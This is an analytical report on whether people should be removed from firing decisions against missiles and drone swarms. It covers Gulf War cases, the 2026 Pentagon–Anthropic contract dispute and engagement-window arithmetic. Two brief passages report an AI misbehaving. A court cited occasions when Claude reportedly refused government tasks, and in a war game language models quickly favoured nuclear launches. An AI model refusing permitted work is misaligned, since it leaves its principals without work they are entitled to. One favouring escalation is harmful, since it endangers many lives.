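# Human reaction time and automated defence: the case for removing people from targeting decisions against missiles and drone swarms

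## How a defensive engagement works and where a person decides

Automatic air defence uses weapons that can select an incoming missile, aircraft or drone and fire at it without a person approving the shot. About 40 militaries have fielded such weapons since the early 1980s, according to Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on them, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided rotary cannon that many warships carry as a close-in weapon, the last layer of defence against a missile that has got past all the others.

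Officials, officers and companies now argue that people should no longer take part in the decision to fire, because some attacks leave a defender only seconds or bring more targets than people can judge one at a time. That decision is one step in a longer sequence, and a case from the 1991 Gulf War shows where in the sequence it comes.

### One missile, step by step

On 25 February 1991 the American battleship USS Missouri was shelling the coast of Kuwait, supported by the British destroyer HMS Gloucester and the American frigate USS Jarrett. At about 4:52 a.m. Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship cruise missiles from a site south of Kuwait City. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts that an American attack aircraft reported two plumes at the launch site, and that one missile soon fell into the sea. The other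 flew towards the Missouri. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* gives the missile's speed as 605 knots, about ten nautical miles a minute, and its height as 375 feet.

**Detection.** Gloucester's radar picked up a fast-moving contact as it left the coastline 21 miles to the west, according to the official British despatch on the war in The Gazette. A radar turns an echo into a mark on a screen, and a person or a piece of software then has to treat that mark as worth attention. The engagement window runs from the detection of an incoming weapon to the last moment the defender can still stop it. At ten miles a minute, the Silkworm would have needed roughly two minutes to reach the ships. The window was shorter than that because an interceptor needs time to reach its target.

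**Tracking.** Computers join successive radar echoes into a single moving object with a course, speed and height. People then report it up the chain of command. In a film held by the Imperial War Museums, a Royal Navy operations room crew act out the routine. The long-range radar operator reports an intruder, and the warfare officer in charge of air defence contacts the captain and issues the highest air warning. The crew launch chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting strips that lure a missile away), and one of the ship's systems confirms the intruder's altitude, heading and speed. According to the catalogue, the shots are not quite in order, so the film is a better guide to who does what than to when.

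**Identification** means deciding whether the object is hostile, friendly or civilian, and on Gloucester it was the hard part. American warplanes were returning to their carrier, and the new blip looked just like theirs. Michael Riley, the officer watching the radar, concluded within a minute that it was a missile. Connors, in *Psychologist Gary Klein has helped the US President make critical decisions*, describes how experts later reviewed the radar tapes. Riley said that the contact had been moving faster than the aircraft, but nobody could have worked out its speed in the time he had. Further analysis suggested that the missile, which flew lower than the jets, took longer to emerge from the radar echoes off the land and so first appeared farther out to sea than a jet would have. Riley had watched a great many returning jets, and this difference made the missile seem faster to him. This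 explanation is a reconstruction after the fact. If it is correct, Riley identified the missile correctly but gave the wrong reason.

**Choice of weapon.** A group of warships has several defences with different ranges. The Los Angeles Times explainer *Shielding U.S. Warships*, from the same month, puts chaff and electronic jamming at under two miles from the ship and the Phalanx, which fires 3,000 rounds a minute, at one mile. Gloucester carried Sea Dart, a surface-to-air missile with a much longer range. Jarrett's Phalanx could not engage the Silkworm, which stayed out of range. Matching a weapon to a target is largely geometry, and a computer can do it. On American ships with Aegis, a combined radar and command system that follows many targets at once, computers could also take control of the weapons "if desired".

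**Authorisation.** Someone with the authority to fire has to approve the launch, either at the time or in advance. Decision latency is the part of the window that a person or a command chain spends deciding. The despatch credits Gloucester's operations room team with assessing the contact and firing two Sea Darts in less than a minute. John Tighe, a Royal Navy commander, told reporters at the time that the missiles left the ship less than 50 seconds after detection, according to an Associated Press story reproduced on the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. Those figures cover everything from the first echo to the launch, so the decision itself took less time.

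Defense Media Network gives a slower account, in which word of the attack went back and forth between radar operators and an area command centre for nearly a minute before it reached Gloucester. That account gets the American frigate's name wrong, and the despatch is the better authority. Still, the slower account points to a kind of delay that has little to do with human reflexes. A crew can lose time on messages as well as on judgement, and a shorter chain of command would fix only the delay from messages.

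**Firing.** Gloucester launched its two missiles. From then on guidance equipment did the steering, and the crew could only watch.

**Assessment** means judging whether the shot worked and whether another is needed. Tighe said that one Sea Dart scored a direct hit. Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* reports that flares and chaff had confused the Silkworm's guidance, and that it had already crossed close behind the battleship when Gloucester shot it down. By that account, the Sea Dart destroyed a missile that might have missed anyway. With a single missile, the question matters mostly to historians, but against twenty, a crew or computer that cannot tell whether a target is finished will waste interceptors on it or leave it flying.

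The same sequence can run much faster. Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney, faced anti-ship ballistic missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen in 2023 and 2024. He said the whole sequence took between nine and 20 seconds, as Military Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* (2024) reports. That leaves a captain little time to deliberate, so Robertson made much of what he decided before the Houthis launched anything. He told reporters that he had to have complete confidence in his tactical action officers (who direct the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf), his watch teams and the systems that protect the ship, according to Task & Purpose.

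### Three arrangements of control

Engineers can automate nearly every step in this sequence, and navies automated several of them long ago. The dispute is about authorisation and the identification it depends on. Three arrangements are possible.

Under *approval per target*, often called having a "human in the loop", the machine may find, track and classify the target and recommend a weapon, but a person must authorise each engagement. Gloucester's Sea Darts are an example.

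Under *supervised automatic fire*, also called "human on the loop", the system engages on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The Missouri's crew adopted it that morning by switching the ship's four Phalanx guns from standby to auto-engage, but the guns did not fire. That afternoon HMS Exeter, another British destroyer, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited and warned of a probable missile. The Missouri put up chaff, which came down between the Missouri and the Jarrett. The Jarrett's crew had already set its Phalanx to auto-engage, and the gun locked on to the chaff and fired without anyone on board choosing the target. Its 20-millimetre rounds struck the Missouri, causing what the US Navy reported as superficial damage. (Military Wiki treats this and the dawn attack as one event, but The War Zone separates them, which fits better with the Jarrett having been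 out of range in the morning.)

Under *fully automatic fire*, the system engages on its own and nobody can stop it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official who writes on autonomous weapons, objects to the common remark that Aegis has done this for decades. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he says the true equivalent would be to set an Aegis ship to full automatic mode, point it at enemy territory and have everybody get off. He thinks this would be far riskier, since crews have always been there to turn the system off.

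A crewed ship can end up as unsupervised as an empty one. A person with a stop button has a veto only if the engagement lasts long enough for them to notice a mistake and press it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compares this to stock trading, where people cannot step in within milliseconds and sudden crashes have followed. Whether fire is supervised or fully automatic therefore depends partly on how much time the engagement allows, and a system can go from one to the other without anyone changing a setting.

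The hardware also does not determine which arrangement is in force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. The same drone could run under any of the three arrangements, depending on what its owner permits.

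### Deciding before the attack

A *standing authorisation* is a human decision, made before an attack, to let a system fire automatically within set limits of place, time and target type. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American policy group ARI, describes Phalanx, Aegis and the US Army's Patriot missile system as able to select and engage targets "under defined conditions" without a human trigger-pull for every shot. A person still has to define those conditions and switch the system on. The US Department of Defense's policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) likewise expects engagements to stay within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions.

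An Iraqi warplane's attack on the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf in May 1987, which killed 37 sailors, showed how much depends on the earlier decision. Captain Glenn Brindel said he had no warning of a launch until a lookout saw the missile coming, with only a few seconds left. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports that his crew were switching the Phalanx from manual to automatic when the first of two missiles exploded against the hull. Brindel normally kept the gun in manual so that it would not fire on friendly aircraft or ships in a crowded sea. In the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, an unnamed industry source disputed that reasoning, saying that in any mode a crew could program the system to look only for certain things, such as an object moving at the speed of a rocket. Pentagon officials would not discuss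 whether the Stark's gun could be set to distinguish targets this way.

Brindel and his critic disagreed about the terms of a standing authorisation. Brindel treated it as either on or off, while his critic treated it as a set of limits that a captain could draw tightly enough to leave the gun on.

A standing authorisation gives the person hours or days to think instead of seconds, but the person has to decide about a class of objects that nobody has yet seen. The Gloucester case shows why that can be difficult. If someone had asked Riley beforehand for a rule to separate missiles from returning jets, he would presumably have named speed, which nobody could have determined in time. A rule based on where a contact first appears would have worked better, but nobody seems to have known that until the analysts had finished studying the tapes.

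According to Horowitz, people remain responsible throughout. An operator who sees too many missiles coming can switch the Phalanx to automatic, and a person is still accountable for that decision.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the case for taking people out of defensive decisions comes to this:

1. The engagement window is shorter than the time people need to decide, or the targets outnumber the people available to judge them.
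2. A machine can decide within the window.
3. The machine decides well enough.
4. No other remedy would serve, such as earlier warning or earlier authorisation.
5. So people should come out of the decision.

The opening premise combines two separate claims, one about speed and one about numbers. The Carney's nine seconds illustrate the first. The second concerns the *saturation attack*, which brings more simultaneous targets than the defence can handle in the time available. Such an attack can use slow, cheap drones, each of which would leave an operator ample time if it came on its own. Either claim could be true without the other, and they may call for different remedies.

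Step 3 needs a standard for "well enough". A defence can fail by letting a missile through or by shooting down a friendly aircraft, and a setting that reduces one error tends to increase the other. To judge an automated system fairly, the standard should also compare it with what a real crew would do in the same few seconds, which may be much worse than what a rested officer would do with an hour and a full set of radar tapes.

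The conclusion is the slipperiest part, because "out of the decision" can mean three things:

- **No approval per target.** People set the limits, switch the system on, watch it and can stop it. This is supervised automatic fire, and the Missouri's guns were under it in 1991.
- **No veto.** People set the limits and switch the system on, but after that nobody can intervene. This is fully automatic fire under a standing authorisation, as on Scharre's abandoned ship.
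- **No human decision at all.** The system also determines when to start firing automatically, and against what. Nobody has authorised the engagement, either at the time or in advance.

What the earlier steps must establish, especially step 4, depends on which of these an advocate wants. An advocate who wants to drop only the approval of each target can accept earlier authorisation, since supervised automatic fire works that way, but must rule out remedies that would keep a person approving each shot, such as earlier warning, more operators or a shorter chain of command. An advocate who wants to drop the veto must also show that a watching human gets in the way or cannot act in time to be useful. An advocate who wants to remove every human decision must show that a standing authorisation fails too, and a short engagement window is not evidence of that, because a commander can write the authorisation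 in advance, without time pressure.

The steps also call for different kinds of evidence. The engagement window for a single missile follows from speeds and detection ranges by simple arithmetic. Testing whether people can decide within that window requires experiments on people. Simulations can test what happens when many targets arrive together, though their results depend on what the modeller assumes about the attackers and the crew. Scenarios, including those that Pentagon officials put forward in 2026, show how much time and how many targets a speaker has in mind, but the numbers need support from other evidence.

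Systems already in service are the best evidence that a machine can decide in time. They are weaker evidence that it decides well, because a gun that spends years on standby makes few decisions that anyone can check. Better evidence on that point comes from wars in which defenders have faced hundreds of drones, and from accident investigations that cover the mistakes of both crews and machines. The wars also bear on step 4, since they show what defenders did when approving every shot became difficult and whether anything short of automatic fire worked. Measurements alone cannot settle how far people should withdraw, because that depends partly on who should answer for a wrong shot. The evidence on that question is in the rules that states have written for themselves.

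## Scenarios: how officials put the argument in 2026

In early 2026 a contract dispute brought this argument into the news. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), was renegotiating terms with the American company Anthropic. Its large language model, Claude, can answer questions and, given the right tools, carry out tasks on its own. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Michael wanted to allow every lawful use, and he argued against the weapons restriction by describing attacks that he thought no human could stop.

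### Three attacks

In one scenario, a Chinese hypersonic missile, flying at more than five times the speed of sound, leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. Michael told a podcast in March that a human operator might not be able to make out the target by eye, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He thought an automatic response carried little risk, because it would happen in space against something that was "trying to get you". Speaking to Pirate Wires (2026), he described a barrage instead of a single missile, and added that there was a safe way to destroy it that a human could not carry out. Neither report gives a basis for the 90-second figure, and whether it is realistic depends on speeds and detection ranges.

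In another scenario, hundreds of drones descend on a military base at night while everyone is asleep, and an AI-guided laser could shoot them down. Michael asked on the podcast who could oppose that.

The third scenario is Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would put some of its weapons in orbit. Michael told Pirate Wires that it was impractical to station people in space to see, target and shoot a missile in the 90 seconds available. Software might have to tell a decoy from a warhead and choose a weapon to suit the trajectory. But a crew on the ground could approve a satellite's shot, so the argument for removing people depends on how long the message and the decision would take.

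Others had made the case before Michael, though not all of them took it as far. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the Pentagon would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reaction time, and gave cyber and electronic warfare as examples. General John Murray, who led the US Army's Futures Command, was concerned with the number of targets rather than the speed of a missile, as in Michael's example. He asked in 2021 whether anyone could pick targets out of a swarm and make a hundred separate decisions, and whether a human in the loop was necessary.

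Companies also make this case, including some that sell automated defences. Anduril makes the Altius drone and sells interceptors that target other drones, and its founder, Palmer Luckey, publicly argues for autonomous weapons. Anduril stands to earn more if armies conclude that people are too slow. That is a good reason to want independent test results, though it does not make Luckey wrong.

### What the scenarios settle in advance

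In each of Michael's stories, the object is hostile, the shot is safe and nobody could have decided earlier. These details settle the hard questions in advance and leave only the question of speed, where a machine will beat a person. The ticking-bomb story used in arguments about torture is similar, because the prisoner is always guilty and always knows where the bomb is.

The missile scenario leaves out the step of deciding whether a radar contact is hostile. That was Michael Riley's entire difficulty on HMS Gloucester in 1991, when a blip on his radar looked just like a returning American jet. The Golden Dome version includes the need to sort warheads from decoys, but it still assumes that an attack is under way. In January 1995, Russian radar crews briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. An automatic defence in orbit could also have to determine whether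 an attack is happening, and faster reactions would not help it do so.

The shot's safety depends on what else is in the way. In space there is little to hit by mistake, but the sky over a base can hold American drones, helicopters and the occasional lost civilian aircraft. Michael himself listed the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace, among the bodies whose rules already bind the department.

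The claim that nobody could have decided earlier is weakest for the sleeping base. Somebody bought the laser, installed it and switched it on before the soldiers went to bed, and presumably somebody decided where it could point. Those decisions amount to a standing authorisation. A sentry could also stay awake beside a stop button while the others slept. The scenario is therefore a good argument against requiring approval for each target, but not against deciding in advance. It is an argument against the sentry's veto only if the attack would be over before the sentry could use it.

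Scenarios are useful for testing rules. If a rule forbids all automatic fire, a single case in which obeying it would get people killed for nothing is enough to show that the rule is too broad. Michael's cases do show that, but they cannot show how often the objects over a base at night are all hostile, or how often a machine would judge them correctly, because he made up both the objects and the machine.

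### Anthropic's answer

By Michael's own account, Anthropic largely gave way on these cases. He told Pirate Wires that its negotiators granted an exception for the drone swarm and were open to using AI to pick out warheads. He said they told him the missile barrage might qualify, but that he should call them each time he needed an exception.

An unnamed defence official told the Washington Post that Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile. According to the official, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied roughly that the military could call Anthropic and they would work it out. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), which carries the Post's report, quotes a company spokesperson calling this account of Amodei's reply "patently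 false" and saying that Anthropic had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Michael answered that 20 people in the room could back him up.

The Pentagon's versions do not quite match. The missile is ballistic in one and hypersonic in another. The Post reported that the meeting was in January, while Michael told a court that it took place on 4 December 2025. There may have been more than one conversation.

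Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in operational decisions, and he traced that accusation to the same phone call. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no evidence in the record that the company had sought any such restriction beyond its usage policies. Those policies were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or shut it down once the department had it. On those facts, an officer with 90 seconds left could have fired without waiting for Anthropic's approval, and any dispute over the contract could have been settled later.

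Even if Michael is right about the call, the delay would come from a supplier, so it is not evidence about human reaction time. A sergeant with authority to fire might decide in two seconds, and the Pentagon would still object to ringing Anthropic. The Pentagon could also free itself from every supplier's conditions and still have a person approve each shot. The dispute mixed the question of who may restrict the military with the question of whether people are too slow.

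Anthropic's stated objection was about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He said he had offered to work with the department on improving the systems' reliability, and that it had not accepted. In remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he spoke of a "basic unpredictability" in AI models that nobody had solved. His statement gives no error rate for any task, so it is the judgement of someone who knows the product well rather than a measurement. He also had government contracts and his product's reputation to protect.

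Michael and Amodei could both be right. Navies have run the Phalanx in automatic mode for decades without a language model. If the scenarios show that something needs automating, it is a radar, a tracking program and a gun or laser, and Claude may have no useful part in the engagement. Likewise, doubts about Claude do not apply to a purpose-built laser that only has to track small objects flying towards it.

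The two sides may also have meant different things by "fully autonomous". Amodei defined it as taking humans "out of the loop entirely" and automating the selection and engagement of targets. A laser that a commander has switched on, with a sentry watching, counts as an autonomous weapon system under US policy, but it might not meet his definition.

### Exceptions or a general permission

Michael complained that the exceptions would never end. He told the podcast that he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, and he told Pirate Wires that he could not know every exception for a department of three million people. So the Pentagon asked AI companies to permit "all lawful use". Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

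This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a list, because wars produce situations that nobody foresaw, and a force that has built a supplier's software into its equipment cannot easily replace it during a war. "All lawful use" also has limits. Michael pointed to the department's own policies and safety tests, and its autonomous-weapons directive and April 2026 targeting doctrine would still apply.

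But agreement on the laser only rules out a total ban on autonomous weapons. It does not justify the general permission Michael wants, to use them whenever lawful. The laser is an easy case because its targets carry nobody and are flying at the base, and because people would die if it held fire. An armed drone searching a town for vehicles has none of those features, yet the same permission could cover it. Michael also had uses beyond defence in mind. SecurityWeek reports that the military wants more autonomy for swarms of armed drones and for underwater vehicles, to keep up with China. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) says Michael told Amodei in a February email that his world made no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that same month that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous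 weapons at all, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account of what he needed.

A rule can also fall between a list and a general permission. It can name a class of targets, such as uncrewed objects on course to hit a defended place, within a set area and with a person able to stop the firing. Nobody has to foresee the particular attack. A captain's standing authorisation works this way, and Michael said that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk. On 4 March, the day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and said they were "very close", so he evidently thought agreement was possible.

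Michael's point about offence and defence matters at the edges of the class. Destroying a launcher before it fires is arguably defence. So is shooting down the bomber that carries the missiles, though the bomber has a crew. Because the same weapon can be used for offence or defence, the rule would have to depend on the target and circumstances. Such a rule would still cover all three of his scenarios, but not the offensive uses, for which he would need a separate argument.

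### The dispute in court

The negotiations failed. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger national security systems. The department designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

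In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic, whatever its motives, would add to the restrictions it already builds into Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an American news report, quotes her view that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

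The appeals ruling suggests that the restriction may have had some practical force. Anthropic cannot alter a model that the Pentagon has installed, but it trains each model, and training can make a model refuse. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the judges cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Amodei worried that Claude would attack the wrong thing, while the Pentagon worried that it would refuse to act. Either failure could be fatal in a 90-second engagement, and both are reasons to test a language model very thoroughly before giving it any part in the decision.

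Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael has held his position. He told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those categories are much wider than defence against a missile 90 seconds away. The lawsuits concern procurement law and free speech, so a final ruling will not settle whether a machine should fire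 without waiting for a person.

### Automatic defences facing each other

Even if the machines hit exactly what they aim at, it is dangerous for two hostile forces both to let machines fire, because each may react to the other faster than either government can follow. Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging before most of the loss was reversed within the hour.

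Fighting might begin when a patrol drone strays over a border and one side's defences shoot it down. The other side's software registers a missile launch and a lost aircraft, classifies the launch site as hostile and fires at it. The first side's software treats that as an attack and fires back. By the time a duty officer has reached a minister, people are dead on both sides, although neither leader has made a decision. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out that war has no referee who can call a halt.

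Defenders of automation reply that shooting down a missile is less escalatory than being hit by one. An interceptor that destroys a missile over the sea kills nobody and gives leaders time to think, while a missile that reaches a ship may kill dozens of sailors and put a president under pressure to retaliate.

This reply is convincing for close-in weapons. A Phalanx reaches about a mile, so it cannot start an exchange of strikes on distant bases, but it can still cause an incident. When the Jarrett's gun fired at chaff in 1991, the rounds struck an American battleship, whose crew had every reason to assume a mistake. If they had struck a hostile warship, its captain might have assumed an attack.

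The reply gets weaker as the weapon's reach grows. An orbital interceptor that attacked missiles soon after launch might have to destroy them over another country's territory. If it hit a test rocket, the rocket's owner could fairly call that an attack.

Some reports of the missile scenario suggest retaliation as well as interception. The Washington Post refers to "detection and counterstrike" and SecurityWeek to an "autonomous counterattack", though the words SecurityWeek quotes from Michael concern only hitting the incoming object. An automatic strike on the launcher would be the kind of response that drives a flash war, and the argument that interception kills nobody would not justify it. A senior Pentagon official told the Post that a human would remain in the loop on every decision to use nuclear weapons. The same report mentions a war game at King's College London in which several leading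 language models, including Claude, quickly favoured launching nuclear warheads. That result is a reason not to let such models choose how a country responds to an attack, though it has little bearing on a gun that shoots at drones.

The flash war is also a scenario, and its assumptions are as convenient as those in Michael's. It assumes that both sides have automated, that both systems misread what they see, and that nobody watching steps in. Share trading is a real precedent for the speed, but it doesn't involve weapons. If the danger is real, the obvious precaution is to let systems fire automatically only at objects already heading for the place they defend, and to leave any retaliation to people. That limit would still allow automatic defence against all three of the attacks Michael describes.

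## Calculations: how much time one incoming weapon leaves

A short formula is enough to test Emil Michael's figure of 90 seconds. The engagement window depends on the weapon's speed, the distance at which the defender first detects it and how close the defender can let it come. The radar and the interceptor need part of that window, and a person can use only the rest.

### The formula

Suppose a missile flies straight at a ship at a steady speed *v*, and the ship's radar detects it at a distance *D*. The crew wants to destroy it no closer than a distance *M*. The missile takes (D − M)/v seconds to get from one point to the other. An interceptor with average speed *u* needs M/u seconds to reach the meeting point, so it has to leave that much earlier. The radar and its computer also need a few seconds, *t*, to turn the first echoes into a track that a weapon can use. Subtracting both leaves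 *T*, the time available for a decision:

T = (D − M)/v − M/u − t

or, with the terms in M gathered together:

T = (D − M(1 + v/u))/v − t

If decision latency exceeds T, the interceptor meets the missile too close to the ship or misses its chance altogether.

M cannot be zero because wreckage from a missile that breaks up nearby can still hit the ship. Ousborne, in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, warned that slow interceptors lead to very short-range intercepts and a risk of debris damage. A larger M is safer but leaves less time, because the missile reaches the meeting point sooner and the interceptor takes longer to get there.

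The tracking time t matters most against fast missiles. Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, called reaction time the critical factor in defending a ship against the most advanced threats, and said it depends mainly on how quickly and accurately a track is formed. Engineers usually count reaction time from detection to launch, so it includes both t and whatever part of T the crew uses.

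The National Research Council's *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumed that a hypothetical defence would take eight seconds to track and identify a missile and launch an interceptor, then used nearly the same geometry to calculate how far out the two would meet. The formula here fixes the meeting point and solves for the time instead.

Both methods assume one missile flying at a steady speed, and the formula above also assumes a straight path towards the defender. Real missiles may weave. Janes reports that the British destroyer HMS Dragon shot down a supersonic target in a 2025 exercise, and that such targets fly corkscrew and weaving manoeuvres. The Aster interceptor accelerated to more than four times the speed of sound, but the examples below assume a lower average of 900 metres per second because an interceptor starts from rest.

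### The radar horizon

Against a missile just above the waves, D often depends on the curvature of the Earth. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship cannot see a missile that is still below its horizon. By Pythagoras, the distance from an antenna of height h to the horizon is roughly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius four-thirds of the real one, about 8,500 km. The target's own height extends the distance in the same way. With both heights in metres, the result is:

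radar horizon ≈ 4.12(√h1 + √h2) km

RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page from an electronic warfare handbook, gives the constant as 1.23 for nautical miles and feet, which is almost the same after conversion. The constant for eyesight is 1.06, so the horizon for a lookout or a camera is about 14 per cent closer. An antenna 20 metres up has a line of sight to a missile flying at 5 metres from 27.6 km away.

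That distance is an upper limit. Detection there also depends on the strength of the echo, which falls with the fourth power of distance. A target that reflects a hundredth as much is therefore detectable at about a third of the range.

The air can shorten the detection range further. Anderson (1993), in *Radar Detection of Low-Altitude Targets in a Maritime Environment*, modelled an imaginary radar about 24 metres above the sea and a small target at 5 metres. The horizon was about 29 km away, but in standard air the radar would detect the target only at 13.5 km. It would then lose the target between 8 and 6.4 km because echoes off the water cancelled the direct signal. With a 16-metre layer of moist air on the sea, the predicted range fell to 7.5 km. Trials with a radar on the San Diego coast and targets on a boat showed the same kinds of effect. Moist layers deeper than 8 metres are present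 about three-quarters of the time worldwide, so the horizon figure overstates the detection range for small targets on most days.

### Five worked cases

The table assumes an interceptor speed of 900 metres per second and five seconds to form a track. The speeds and distances are round numbers and do not describe any particular weapon.

| Threat | Speed | Detection distance | Nearest acceptable intercept | Time left for a decision | Gain from one more km of detection |
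|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile at 5 m height | 300 m/s | 27.6 km | 2 km | about 78 s | 3.3 s |
| Supersonic missile at 5 m height | 900 m/s | 27.6 km | 2 km | about 21 s | 1.1 s |
| Small drone, detected early | 30 m/s | 3 km | 0.3 km | about 85 s | 33 s |
| Small drone, detected late | 30 m/s | 500 m | 0.3 km | about 1 s | 33 s |
| Rocket-propelled grenade | 300 m/s | 100 m | not applicable | none; it hits after 0.33 s | none; the launcher is only 100 m away |

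In the top row, the missile takes 85 seconds to fly from 27.6 km to 2 km. Tracking it takes five seconds and the interceptor's flight takes two, which leaves 78. A US Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, gives a shorter time of under a minute between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it. This figure covers both subsonic and supersonic missiles, and a real radar may not detect them right at the horizon.

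HMS Gloucester's engagement in 1991 provides a rough check. Over open water, an antenna 20 metres up could have detected the Silkworm from about 60 km, but Gloucester detected it only 21 miles off, as it left the coast. If the missile had been flying straight at Gloucester, the formula would have given the crew about 100 seconds to decide. The crew managed the engagement, taking roughly half that time from detection to launch.

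The supersonic missile is much harder to stop, and the 21 seconds for a decision are based on firing only once. If the crew wants time for a second shot, and judging the first result and firing again takes five seconds, the first intercept has to happen about 8.5 km out instead of 2 km. That cuts the time for the original decision to about seven seconds. Against the subsonic missile, the same precaution takes only about ten of the 78 seconds. A captain who insists on a chance to correct a miss may therefore have to give up most of the time for avoiding a mistaken shot.

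T is sometimes negative. If Anderson's radar first detected the supersonic missile at 7.5 km, even an instant decision would be about a second too late to stop it 2 km away. The defender would need a faster track, a closer intercept or a better radar, because removing the person would not save the ship. Automating the decision helps only when T is above zero but shorter than the time a person needs.

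The formula does not apply to the grenade, because five seconds of tracking is far longer than its whole flight. People are too slow for this threat, since in a third of a second they can barely react to a flash of light, let alone identify an object and authorise a shot. Vehicle protection systems that stop grenades have to form a track in a small fraction of a second and accept an intercept very close to the vehicle.

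Ship defence engineers dealt with short windows by moving the human decision earlier. Ousborne recommended that operators direct the system through "preestablished doctrine" instead of reacting to each threat. In Whitely's fictional example of a night attack in the Gulf, officers enter the rules for automatic fire earlier in the evening. When missiles appear, the ships alert the officers, who engage the missiles semi-automatically at first and fully automatically for the last shots. Because the rules authorise fire in advance, even a seven-second window is an argument only against requiring human approval for each target.

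### What earlier detection buys

Each extra kilometre of detection distance adds 1/v to the decision time, where v is the weapon's speed. To gain a minute, a defender must extend detection distance by 1.8 km for the drone, 18 km for the subsonic missile and 54 km for the supersonic missile. A base can gain 1.8 km by putting a few sensors beyond its fence. Raising a ship's mast cannot add 54 km, since even doubling the antenna's height from 20 to 40 metres would move the horizon out by only about 7.6 km, adding 25 seconds against the subsonic missile and eight against the supersonic one.

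Raising power is an inefficient way to extend a radar's range. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) notes that the operator controls every term in the standard equation for maximum range except the target's radar cross section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves. But range grows only with the fourth root of power, so doubling it through power alone takes 16 times as much power, and the radar still can't detect targets below the horizon.

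A defender can detect missiles beyond a ship's horizon by placing the sensor elsewhere, such as on an aircraft. According to an award abstract for US Navy research, published by Inknowvation, a ship's own radar may detect a low-flying hypersonic cruise missile only 10 seconds before impact, while a capable radar on an aircraft could detect it 50 to 60 seconds before. The proposal describes the longer warning as a possibility, not a test result. DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to prototype ‘unique’ optical sensor* reports that the Navy has also looked for an optical sensor to warn ships and fixed sites of such missiles, using a network of crewed and uncrewed platforms.

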